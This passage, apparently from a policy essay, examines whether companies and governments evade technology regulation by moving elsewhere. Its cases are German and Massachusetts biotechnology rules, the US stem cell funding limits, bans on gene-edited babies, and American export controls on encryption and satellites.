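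Both companies chose the region for its universities, and the settled rule then helped them choose a city there. Air pollution rules also seemed to affect choices between neighbouring counties more than choices between distant states, although in that case factories favoured the county with laxer rules. Two companies are a small sample, and the Genetics Institute also needed space. A major biotechnology industry also grew up in California, close to other leading universities, which counts against the stronger claim that the ordinance created the industry. Genentech settled in South San Francisco partly because it expected public demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville to avoid expected rules in Berkeley.

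Local rules became more popular with the industry as it grew. In the early 1990s its trade association, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, began offering towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules. Scheffler attributes much of this to bank lending. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to another use, so lenders wanted evidence that neighbours could not block it. Towns were therefore competing for companies by adopting rules rather than by loosening them. But the rules allowed nearly all commercial work, and the NIH had been easing its guidelines since 1979, so this case is poor evidence of how companies would respond to a lasting ban.

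### Hoechst's insulin plant

West Germany also began with research guidelines, issued in 1978, which bound only publicly funded work. Hoechst, a chemical and drug company in Frankfurt, planned to make human insulin with engineered bacteria. Arthur Daemmrich traces the dispute that followed in a chapter of Silvia's *Reversal of Fortune?* (1999). In June 1985 officials approved the plant under an ordinary emissions law. They classed it with wine and cheese making, so it needed no public hearing. Residents who feared air and water pollution organised against it with the Green party's support. According to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*, officials approved the second stage of the $40 million project and then reversed the decision almost at once.

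In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building its plant for genetically engineered insulin. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reported the court's reasoning that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament had specifically allowed gene technology. Hoechst had already spent about $35 million. Throughout the dispute, the American company Eli Lilly sold engineered insulin in Germany that it had made in the United States. The court had not restricted what German patients could buy, so imports could replace the blocked German production.

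Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in the spring of 1990. The act sorted work into four safety levels, set deadlines for officials, and required public hearings for field trials and much commercial production. Scientists complained about the paperwork, which came to nearly a hundred forms even for some of the lowest-risk experiments. The large companies sounded less worried in private than in public. In November 1990 Bayer and Hoechst told the research minister that the act gave them legal certainty and that they could manage the extra administration. They also warned him not to expect a quick boom, because new products would take years to develop.

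Hoechst received approval in 1994, after its application had been pending for more than two years. *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (The Pharma Letter, 1994) valued the plant at $66.8 million. Commercial production began only at the end of the decade. About five of the nine years between the company's first and last approvals came before the 1990 act, when its problem was the lack of a clear German law. The same uncertainty had kept the Genetics Institute out of Somerville, but Hoechst could not solve it by moving to the next town.

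### Why German companies invested in America

In his foreword to the 1999 volume, Silvia blames the 1990 act for stunting German biotechnology. He says several chemical companies moved research abroad and thousands of entrepreneurs left, though he cites no source for that number. In the same book, Daemmrich doubts that regulation explains most of the investment in America.

The timing supports Daemmrich, because Hoechst made its best-known American investment in 1981, nine years before the act. It promised Massachusetts General Hospital $70 million over ten years for a new department of molecular biology. In return it got first choice of the department's patents and licences, and training places for its scientists, whom it intended to use the new methods back in Germany. Bayer, Schering and other German companies also made deals with American biotechnology firms during the 1980s. The United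 States had attractions that no change in German safety law could have supplied. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living micro-organisms, and Genentech's shares rose from $35 to $89 within twenty minutes of going on sale.

German regulation played a larger part in BASF's decision in 1988 to build a $100 million research centre in Worcester, Massachusetts. Bain wrote in *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence* that the company wanted to escape environmentalists and regulators at home and to find new markets. The choice of Worcester also shows the value of settled rules. Leff, writing for the trade publication BioWorld, reported that the site already had its permits and needed no environmental review, and that its only drawback was being too far from Harvard and MIT for a daily commute.

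Production was probably more sensitive to the rules than research, because a factory doesn't need to be near a leading university. German restrictions also held up a BASF plant for a cancer drug and another company's plant for a blood hormone. In Switzerland, Ciba-Geigy spent two years arguing for a $150 million factory in Basel and then decided to build it in nearby France.

Daemmrich also looked for signs of a wider exodus in American investment statistics. Investment in the chemical sector, which includes drugs and biotechnology, held steady at about $2 billion a year through the 1980s. German investment grew significantly only from about 1992, when Germany was beginning to relax its rules. This is some evidence that companies were not leaving to escape regulation, but the category is so broad that even a $100 million laboratory would hardly show in it, and research contracts don't count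 as direct investment. His employment figures are less useful because the number given for German-owned companies, more than five million American workers, looks like a total for all foreign-owned companies.

Patent figures are also hard to interpret. Germany's share of the world's biotechnology patents fell from 20% in 1980 to 12% in 1995, while the American share rose from 30% to nearly 50%. But ten of those fifteen years came before the act, and Germany's share could fall even if its number of patents rose. Public hostility may also have harmed the industry independently of the law. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011) describes research by Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L.G. Thomas, who argue that the movement against biotechnology helped set back German drug companies that had been among the first in the field.

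This evidence is not enough to estimate the effect as a percentage. American science and capital would probably have drawn most of the research investment under any German law. Legal uncertainty and local opposition in Germany drove more of it to the United States in the late 1980s, and they harmed manufacturing more than research. There is little sign that the United States defected, since it had relaxed its research controls for domestic reasons before most of the German dispute began.

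### What happened after 1993

Germany loosened the act in December 1993. The revision shortened the paperwork, dropped the requirement for formal approval of experiments at the lowest level of risk and replaced some public hearings with written objections. Scientists had campaigned for it by warning that Germany was falling behind, and unemployment after reunification made the promise of new companies more attractive. The revision was partly a response to foreign competition, as one would expect in a race to the bottom. But European directives of 1990 limited how far Germany could go, and in 1992 the European Commission complained that German law was too weak in places.

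German biotechnology companies then multiplied. In Silvia's volume, Horst Domdey, a biochemist who left his university post in Munich to work in the industry, reports that by mid-1998 Germany had 173 companies doing biotechnology research and development, about 14% of the American total of 1,270. Because most of the German companies were new and small, he suggests dividing their number by about seven for a fair comparison, which would reduce the 14% to about 2%.

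The new law was only one of several changes. When Domdey started his company in about 1994, Munich had two venture capital firms, each making one biotechnology deal a year. Four years later it had sixteen, seven of which invested in biotechnology and made up to ten deals a year. A company could also borrow two marks from public development banks for each mark it raised from venture capital, and then apply for grants. The federal government ran BioRegio, a contest in which regions competed for money to build up local biotechnology. The industry later grew faster in the winning regions than in the others, although the same gene law applied to all. That suggests the subsidies mattered, but the government had picked regions that were already strong.

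The recovery lasted but was modest. *BioRegio, BioProfile and the Rise of the German Biotech Industry* concludes that the contests helped the industry start but could not make it self-sustaining. According to the *Dt. Biotechnologie Report 2012* (2012), Germany had 552 companies focused mainly on biotechnology in 2011. They employed about 16,300 people, an average of 30 each, and had revenues of €2.6 billion. Germany had regained companies within five years of changing the law, but the United States kept the lead it had built in the 1980s.

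Crop research did not recover in the same way. When the Max Planck Society, a public research organisation, planted Germany's first genetically modified field trial in Cologne in 1990, between 100 and 200 protesters blockaded the gates. After activists destroyed later plots of modified potatoes, the society's researchers decided to move trials to Slovenia. In 2012 BASF stopped developing modified crops for Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina, cutting about 140 European jobs. According to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*, the company blamed consumers as well as politicians. The 1993 revision had not made Europeans want the crops.

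## Stem cells and gene-edited embryos

When the United States limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries continued to support it. But most countries with a rule on gene-edited babies forbid them, including nearly all of those that supported stem cell research.

### The American funding limit

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hope to use them to repair damaged organs. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. The method destroyed embryos a few days old, which many Americans considered wrong. Congress already barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos, and Thomson had relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

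On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which federal grants could pay for research on existing stem cell lines (stocks of cells that keep dividing and that laboratories can share), but not for making new lines or studying them. These limits did not apply to companies, charities or state governments. The policy released the first federal grants for this research, but *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) explains that before Bush's election many scientists had expected more, and they saw the policy as a restriction.

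Most of the approved lines had grown on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them a poor basis for treating patients. Scientists with federal grants had to keep any work on newer lines in a separate laboratory. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources away from other things. President Obama reversed the policy in March 2009.

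### The effect on American research

To measure the policy's effect, Furman and colleagues compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes, which the policy did not cover. Both fields had their breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, scientists thought them about equally important, and laboratories did not work on both. The policy probably did affect research on adult or animal stem cells, which looks like a closer match, because scientists put off by the policy could switch to that research.

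The study counted the papers published up to 2007 that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, separating American authors from foreign ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that American and foreign citing papers on RNA interference both doubled, while in stem cell research the American ones grew by half and the foreign ones tripled. Because growth was equal in RNA interference, American stem cell papers would be expected to triple too. They reached only half that level, so the estimated American shortfall is 50%.

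The estimated shortfall in American output was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. But by 2007, output was statistically indistinguishable from the expected level.

Displacement may have inflated these figures, as in any such comparison, if scientists abroad took up work because the Americans held back. There is some sign that they did. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said that American reluctance gave their countries a real chance in the field.

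The 2001 figure can hardly be an effect of the August announcement either. Furman and colleagues say a project takes six months to a year to go from start to publication, so most papers that the announcement influenced would have appeared in 2002 or later. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election but accept that other causes may have contributed.

Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem cell research. They saw an early lag, but scientists worldwide published only 42 of these papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the early years barely affect the total. Their method credits a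 paper to every country with an author on it. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, so the American share could stay high even if more of the laboratory work took place abroad.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both are consistent with a setback of a few years in a very young field and no lasting loss of the American lead. Neither measured patents or treatments, so the harm to patients from the delay is unknown. The policy had a clearer effect on the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American researchers fell about 6% behind in deriving new cell lines, relative to their performance in the field as a whole.

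### How scientists got around the limit

Rich universities recovered first. Furman and colleagues put the average shortfall at about 33% for the top 25 American universities and 46% for other American institutions. The top 25 recovered almost completely after 2003, while the rest had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Few universities could raise as much as Harvard, so the limit concentrated the field in places that were already strong.

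Scientists also worked with colleagues abroad. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell short in 2001 but not afterwards. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans in this field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. This looks like regulatory arbitrage that didn't require anyone to emigrate, since the foreign partner could do the work that American grants would not cover.

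State governments then began to compete for the research. In November 2004 Californians voted for Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research. No state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the national recovery had begun. But by 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year, about ten times what the federal government had spent in 2005. From about that time, publications rose sharply in the states that had funded the research early and declined in those that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American publications.

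### Whether other countries defected

Furman and colleagues write that Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support in the hope of gaining an advantage in the field, although they had far less money than American funders. In 2003, Singapore opened Biopolis, a S$500 million research park for all the biomedical sciences. Singapore and Israel each produced about 4% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with about 1% in the two comparison fields.

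But few countries changed their rules in response to the American policy. Britain, for example, extended its law to allow stem cell research on embryos in January 2001, seven months before Bush's announcement. These governments mostly did not share the American objection to using embryos and would probably have permitted the research anyway. They gained from American restraint without weakening their own controls, so this is at most a mild case of defection.

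Countries with stricter controls did much worse than the United States. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries where law or custom constrained the research itself, including Germany, Italy, France and Japan. Together they produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of those on other stem cells over the same years and 25% of those on RNA interference. Some of their scientists may have shared the public's objections and would have avoided the work anyway, which could explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a legal restriction reduces a country's research far more than a limit on one source of funding does.

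### The prohibition on gene-edited babies

A change to the genes of an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey of fourteen countries that permitted embryonic stem cell research, thirteen of which prohibited such heritable changes. The United States did not ban them outright but restricted them through its drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health.

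In the most recent count, Fortune (2025) reported that 70 countries ban embryo editing, by law or through limits on funding. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* includes an older survey of 39 countries. Of these, 25 had a ban in legislation and four had one only in guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce. Nine had ambiguous rules, and the survey classed the United States separately as restrictive.

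China was one of the four countries that relied on guidelines. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to alter a gene called CCR5. He hoped this would make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father had. Doctors already had safe ways to stop a father from infecting his children, so the girls bore the risks of an untested procedure for little benefit.

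Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui's experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A government looking for an advantage over its rivals could have protected him, since China had just become the first country with gene-edited children and its law on the subject was vague. The charge, "illegal medical practice", came from a broad statute, according to an account carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited embryo. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that leading scientists elsewhere responded to the experiment by calling in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. The public outcry probably made countries less inclined to allow the work, since any that did would have had to defend He's methods.

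No treaty coordinates these national rules. Dozens of governments have so far adopted much the same one, largely through separate decisions. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework for governing human genome editing in 2021, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* describes the worldwide arrangements as fragmented and largely voluntary. The WHO framework was supposed to be reviewed after three years, but no review had appeared by the end of 2025. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still calling for credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

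### Companies looking for a permissive country

In August 2025, Manhattan Project became the first company to announce openly that it wanted to create gene-edited babies. Michigan Public (2025) reported that its co-founder, Cathy Tie, promised to work transparently. Some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the American rules. At about the same time, Stein (2025) reported for NPR that He Jiankui was out of prison and vowing to resume his work.

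A second company, Preventive, has drawn more attention because of its backers. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the San Francisco company had been searching for places that allow embryo editing. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the husband of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The article also reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the conversations, that executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part.

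The Independent and USC's *Build-A-Baby* both name the United Arab Emirates as a country Preventive was considering, but The Independent attributes this to The Wall Street Journal, so it is not independent confirmation. None of these reports describes a laboratory moving, a pregnancy abroad or a government loosening its law to attract the business. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, May 2026) still described the plans of Preventive and another company, Origin Genomics, as aims. The only movement so far is that Preventive has raised $30 million and is looking for a location where it can use some of the money.

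Three-person IVF, a related treatment, has already moved abroad. Doctors combine the parents' genes with a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA of their own, to prevent certain inherited diseases. The United States prohibits the treatment. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy summarised an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. Clinics have also promoted it for other purposes, without evidence that it works for them.

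Three-person IVF shows how patients could get around a ban on embryo editing. They can travel for a single treatment and return home pregnant, and a small clinic needs much less equipment than a drug factory. A few permissive countries could serve the whole world. But the countries that now host three-person IVF seem never to have had a rule on it, which may reflect neglect more than a plan to profit from other countries' restraint.

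### Why so few governments defected

The simplest explanation is that a government would gain little by allowing embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one, so few need editing. If an edit goes wrong, the harm falls first on children born in the country that allowed it. As in the earlier game where most of the harm fell at home, control is the better choice whatever other governments do. Stem cell research, by contrast, offered possible treatments for millions of patients, and the embryos it used were often left over from fertility treatment, so more governments thought the benefit outweighed the moral objections.

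Other explanations don't depend on governments calculating national gain. Governments may copy one another, as the economist Robin Hanson argues, and scientists may refuse to do work that their colleagues despise. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for evidence of such forces in other fields. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The table gives the estimates for three cases in the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

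| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Challenge trials of vaccines, for COVID-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a harmful trial than from blocking a useful one |

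In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them, which can be much faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. The first COVID challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. A company that had infected volunteers against the rules could have been fined, and would also have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps its business.

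The estimates in the table are very rough, and they mostly measure what society lost, while the incentive to defect depends on how much one company or government could have kept for itself. Pfizer could not have charged for all the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved, and much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which nobody can sell. AI Impacts calls this difference the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case it has not investigated.

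Governments also made different choices about nuclear power. Italy banned it, while neighbouring France, which had similar access to the technology, built a great deal of it. Strong opposition in one country can therefore last for decades without spreading to the next. A taboo among scientists can also collapse quickly, as it did with geoengineering. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years, but large-scale deployment still hasn't followed.

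### Whether restraint would survive a more valuable technology

One objection is that restraint is easy while a technology is not yet worth much, since there is little temptation to sell a procedure that doesn't work reliably. On this view, the near-universal prohibition of gene-edited babies is weak evidence of how governments will behave once editing is safe, and even weaker evidence of how they will treat a technology that already earns money.

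*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the technology law researcher Matthijs Maas, partly answers this objection. It lists dozens of technologies that governments or firms delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the weapons governments built and forget the ones they did not. Observers also tend to assume that a technology was never practical once a government has given it up. This makes the objection hard to disprove, since people can explain almost any example of restraint afterwards by saying that the technology lacked value.

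Nuclear weapons are his best example, because every government knew after 1945 that they worked. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned. But several of these countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which made having their own bomb less valuable, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The record shows that many governments can resist a valuable technology, but not that all of them will, and for some technologies a single exception defeats the purpose of the control.

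Maas's other cases are more mixed. He accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Like AI Impacts, Maas set out to find examples of restraint, so his list can't show how often restraint succeeds. He expects restraint to be harder for AI. Governments found it easier to give up technologies that a single institution controlled, or that took many years to develop and had no profitable use along the way, and he thinks AI mostly lacks these features.

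Another problem with the objection is that a technology's value isn't fixed. Restraint can keep it low, so a government that holds back early may be less tempted to develop the technology later. AI Impacts points out that nuclear reactors were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and the experience that came with it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say nobody has shown the method to be safe, but their opposition is one reason the evidence is lacking.

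Embryo editing will probably not get that protection, because doctors can develop much of the same technology by treating people already born. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have used base editing, a newer technique that often works better than earlier forms of CRISPR, on human embryos. The year before, doctors had used a customised version of it to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* adds that patients treated this way can still pass the faulty gene to their children, which gives some of them a reason to want embryo editing. The prohibitions stop doctors from starting pregnancies with edited embryos but do little to slow the tools' improvement, so governments may soon have to decide again, when the procedure is safer and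 more people want it.

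## American export controls on encryption and satellites

An export control restricts sales of a technology to foreigners but lets firms at home go on making and using it. Pollution rules and bans on embryo editing, by contrast, are meant to reduce the activity itself. An export control fails if foreign buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere, and it backfires if someone builds the equivalent because of the control. American companies said this was happening with encryption software in the 1990s and with commercial satellites after 1999. Foreign competitors grew in both industries, but the evidence that the controls caused most of that growth is weak.

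### Encryption weakened for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a network of 1990s computers to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

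In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption as a munition, so firms needed the State Department's approval to export it. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), officials wanted this requirement to delay the spread of strong encryption, which made foreign communications harder for intelligence agencies to read, and to reveal what companies were developing. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys qualified for much lighter rules, and banks could usually get permission for stronger encryption.

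Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser. The boxed version, for sale in the United States and Canada, offered 128-bit keys, while the version anyone could download had weaker encryption. Downloading was so much easier that the weak version became the more common one even in the United States. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 around the world with a 40-bit module, which American users could replace, though many would not.

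A second version of a program was fairly cheap to write but much more expensive to market and support. American information technology firms made about half their sales abroad, so many had good reason to sell a single version with weak encryption everywhere. The National Research Council concluded that the export rules had reduced the strength of encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. The FBI also told the council that the rules might well have slowed the spread of encryption at home.

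The weakened versions left security holes long after the rules had changed. In 2015 security researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could make a modern browser and a website fall back on the 512-bit keys that the export rules had once required for setting up a connection. (These keys work differently from the 40-bit kind and need to be much longer.) By then an attacker could break them with rented computers or calculations done in advance. Many websites still accepted them, fifteen years after American firms last had a legal reason to offer them. The researchers did not establish whether anyone had used the attacks to steal data, so the harm the old settings did is unknown.

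### The growth of foreign encryption

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Six countries had entered the market since then. At least 167 of the products used strong encryption. The researchers judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

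Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group, paid for part of the survey. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes the group as a coalition of more than 100 businesses and associations, including Intel and Microsoft. The funding does not make the count wrong, but the count is weak evidence of the export rules' effect. The internet was growing fast everywhere, and Hoffman and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of the rules, leaving that to later research. They also counted products, not sales. The previous survey had found 963 American products and 656 from the rest of the world.

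Individual companies provide better evidence that the rules helped competitors. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, so the export rules had helped it win a much larger business in banking software. The American limit also created most of the need for a program sold by Baltimore Technologies, based in London, that rerouted traffic from 40-bit browsers through the company's own 128-bit software.

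American firms also found legal ways to supply foreign customers. A company could sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists developing new encryption software. The National Research Council thought this software might be stronger than what American firms could easily export.

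Other governments' export controls were often looser. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, written for the US Congress, explains that the Western allies coordinated strict limits on sensitive exports during the Cold War. They gave up that system in the 1990s, partly because America's allies no longer wanted to bear its economic cost. Its replacement left each country much freer to decide what to control. This is close to jurisdictional defection, although the collapse of the Soviet Union had also removed the main reason for the old system.

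### What the encryption limits cost

Industry forecast very large losses from the controls. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) relayed a newspaper report of a study predicting that American companies would lose up to 30% of the $200 billion in computer sales expected in 2000. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, had sponsored the study. Only $3–6 billion of the predicted losses came from encryption products themselves. The other $30–60 billion came from the computer systems sold with them, assuming that buyers who could not get strong encryption from an American firm would buy the whole system elsewhere.

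The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published another forecast in 1998. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports the forecast's low estimate of $35 billion over five years, and its main author's statement that it was the first systematic calculation from outside the industry. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) gives the high estimate as $96 billion. Key escrow, which would require users to leave a copy of their keys accessible to the authorities, would raise the total to $140 billion. The extra $44 billion is nearly $9 billion a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that key escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year.

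The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The market could be worth a few hundred million dollars a year if it included only specialised security products, or tens of billions if it included every product that might contain encryption. Lost sales were also hard to identify, because a foreign customer who never asked an American firm for a bid might have been deterred by the export rules or by the price.

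Elwell explained that even an accurate figure for lost sales would overstate the cost to the economy, because programmers who can't export one product can make another. From studies of other trade restrictions, he estimated that the economy loses between 5% and 35% of the value of the lost exports. On that basis, a loss of $60 billion in sales would have cost the country between $3 billion and $21 billion. He thought the most likely cost of all American controls on civilian goods with military uses was $2–4 billion a year, or at most about 0.05% of national income. He left out any effect on long-run growth, which he considered too uncertain to estimate.

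The forecasts for 2000 were never properly tested because the government lifted most of the controls that January, having already eased them in 1996 and 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the 2000 change let firms export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries the United States classed as supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) adds that the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

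*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, of which 304 were American and 546 foreign. The American share was therefore about 35%, compared with about 59% in December 1997. The size of the fall means little, because the two surveys used different methods and few products appeared in both the 1999 and 2016 lists. But if the old rules had been the main thing holding American firms back, their share should have risen after 2000, and there is no sign that it did. Schneier and colleagues point instead to the spread of computer science teaching and free code libraries, which had made encryption easier to build anywhere.

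They also write that the 1999 survey showed that export controls did not reduce the availability of encryption around the world. That is probably true for determined buyers, such as foreign banks or spies, but less true for ordinary users, who mostly kept the encryption that came with their browser. The rules probably delayed strong encryption for these users by some years, which was one of the government's aims, but they also delayed it for Americans.

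### Satellites return to the munitions list

A commercial satellite is much harder to build than an encryption program, and a buyer usually waits at least three years for one. The United States had treated satellites as munitions since 1976. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, recounts how the government moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in 1996. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, were then suspected of helping China improve its missiles while investigating failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets. Congress put satellites back on the munitions list, effective March 1999.

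The list comes under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. Manufacturers again needed State Department licences for exports and for technical discussions with foreign customers, and the rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites. The department refused fewer than 1% of applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). But technical agreements took more than three months on average to approve, and firms blamed most of their lost sales on delay.

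The American share of the satellite market fell after the change. The table gives the Air Force Research Laboratory's figures. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, which suits it to television and telephone links.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
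| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

(The first column covers 1996–98 for revenue and 1994–98 for launches.)

Much of the fall came too early for the new rule to have caused it. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, so most of the satellites in the 1999–2001 figures came from orders placed before March 1999. About half of the fall in revenue share, 11 of the 21 percentage points, had happened by then. Via Satellite (2000) reported that world revenue also fell, from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. The magazine thought the controls were hurting American firms but said it might be impossible to determine by how much.

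The late 1990s were also an unusually good time for American manufacturers. Two American satellite telephone companies, Iridium and Globalstar, were launching large groups of mostly American-made satellites into low orbits. Both companies later went bankrupt, and the telecoms slump of 2001 ended other similar plans. Most of this distortion is absent from the figures for geostationary satellites, which show the American share falling by only 10 percentage points, compared with 19 for all commercial communications satellites.

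Hoffner adds that the American share of revenue was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than before the change, with the rule still in force. This weakens the case that the rule caused lasting damage, but the revenue figures include government satellites, so American military orders could have raised the share while exports remained weak.

Company surveys measure lost exports more directly. American firms reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to the licensing process between 2003 and 2006. That was about 17% of their foreign sales but only about 1% of their total revenue, because most of their customers were American. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), firms estimated losses of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. Both estimates come from companies that wanted looser rules, and neither shows whether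 the customers would otherwise have bought from American firms.

The industry as a whole kept growing between 2003 and 2006, when its workforce rose by 22% and its research spending by about 8% a year. In the thesis *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation*, Landry, an Air Force officer, found no significant evidence that the rules had directly affected innovation in the American space industry. Small suppliers suffered more than large manufacturers because compliance costs took a larger share of their sales. Only 19 of the 3,780 organisations in the 2014 survey said the controls had led them to move production or research abroad.

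### Satellites without American parts

The clearest effect was on sales to China. The Space Review reported that after the change, Chinese operators chose no satellites subject to American export rules and bought European ones instead. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite. It supposedly contained no American parts under munitions controls, so a customer could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket without US government approval. The first such launch was in April 2005.

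Alcatel's satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, which continued to sell the design. But the State Department found that the design did contain controlled American parts. Some American suppliers had shipped them without the right licences, and one, Aeroflex of New York, reached a settlement, which the State Department (2013) announced that August. SpaceNews reported that Thales had discontinued its ITAR-free line. In another report, it said that Thales would have needed a long-term investment to replace the American parts. A satellite Thales was building for Turkmenistan could no longer go up on a Chinese rocket, and the American company SpaceX won the launch contract.

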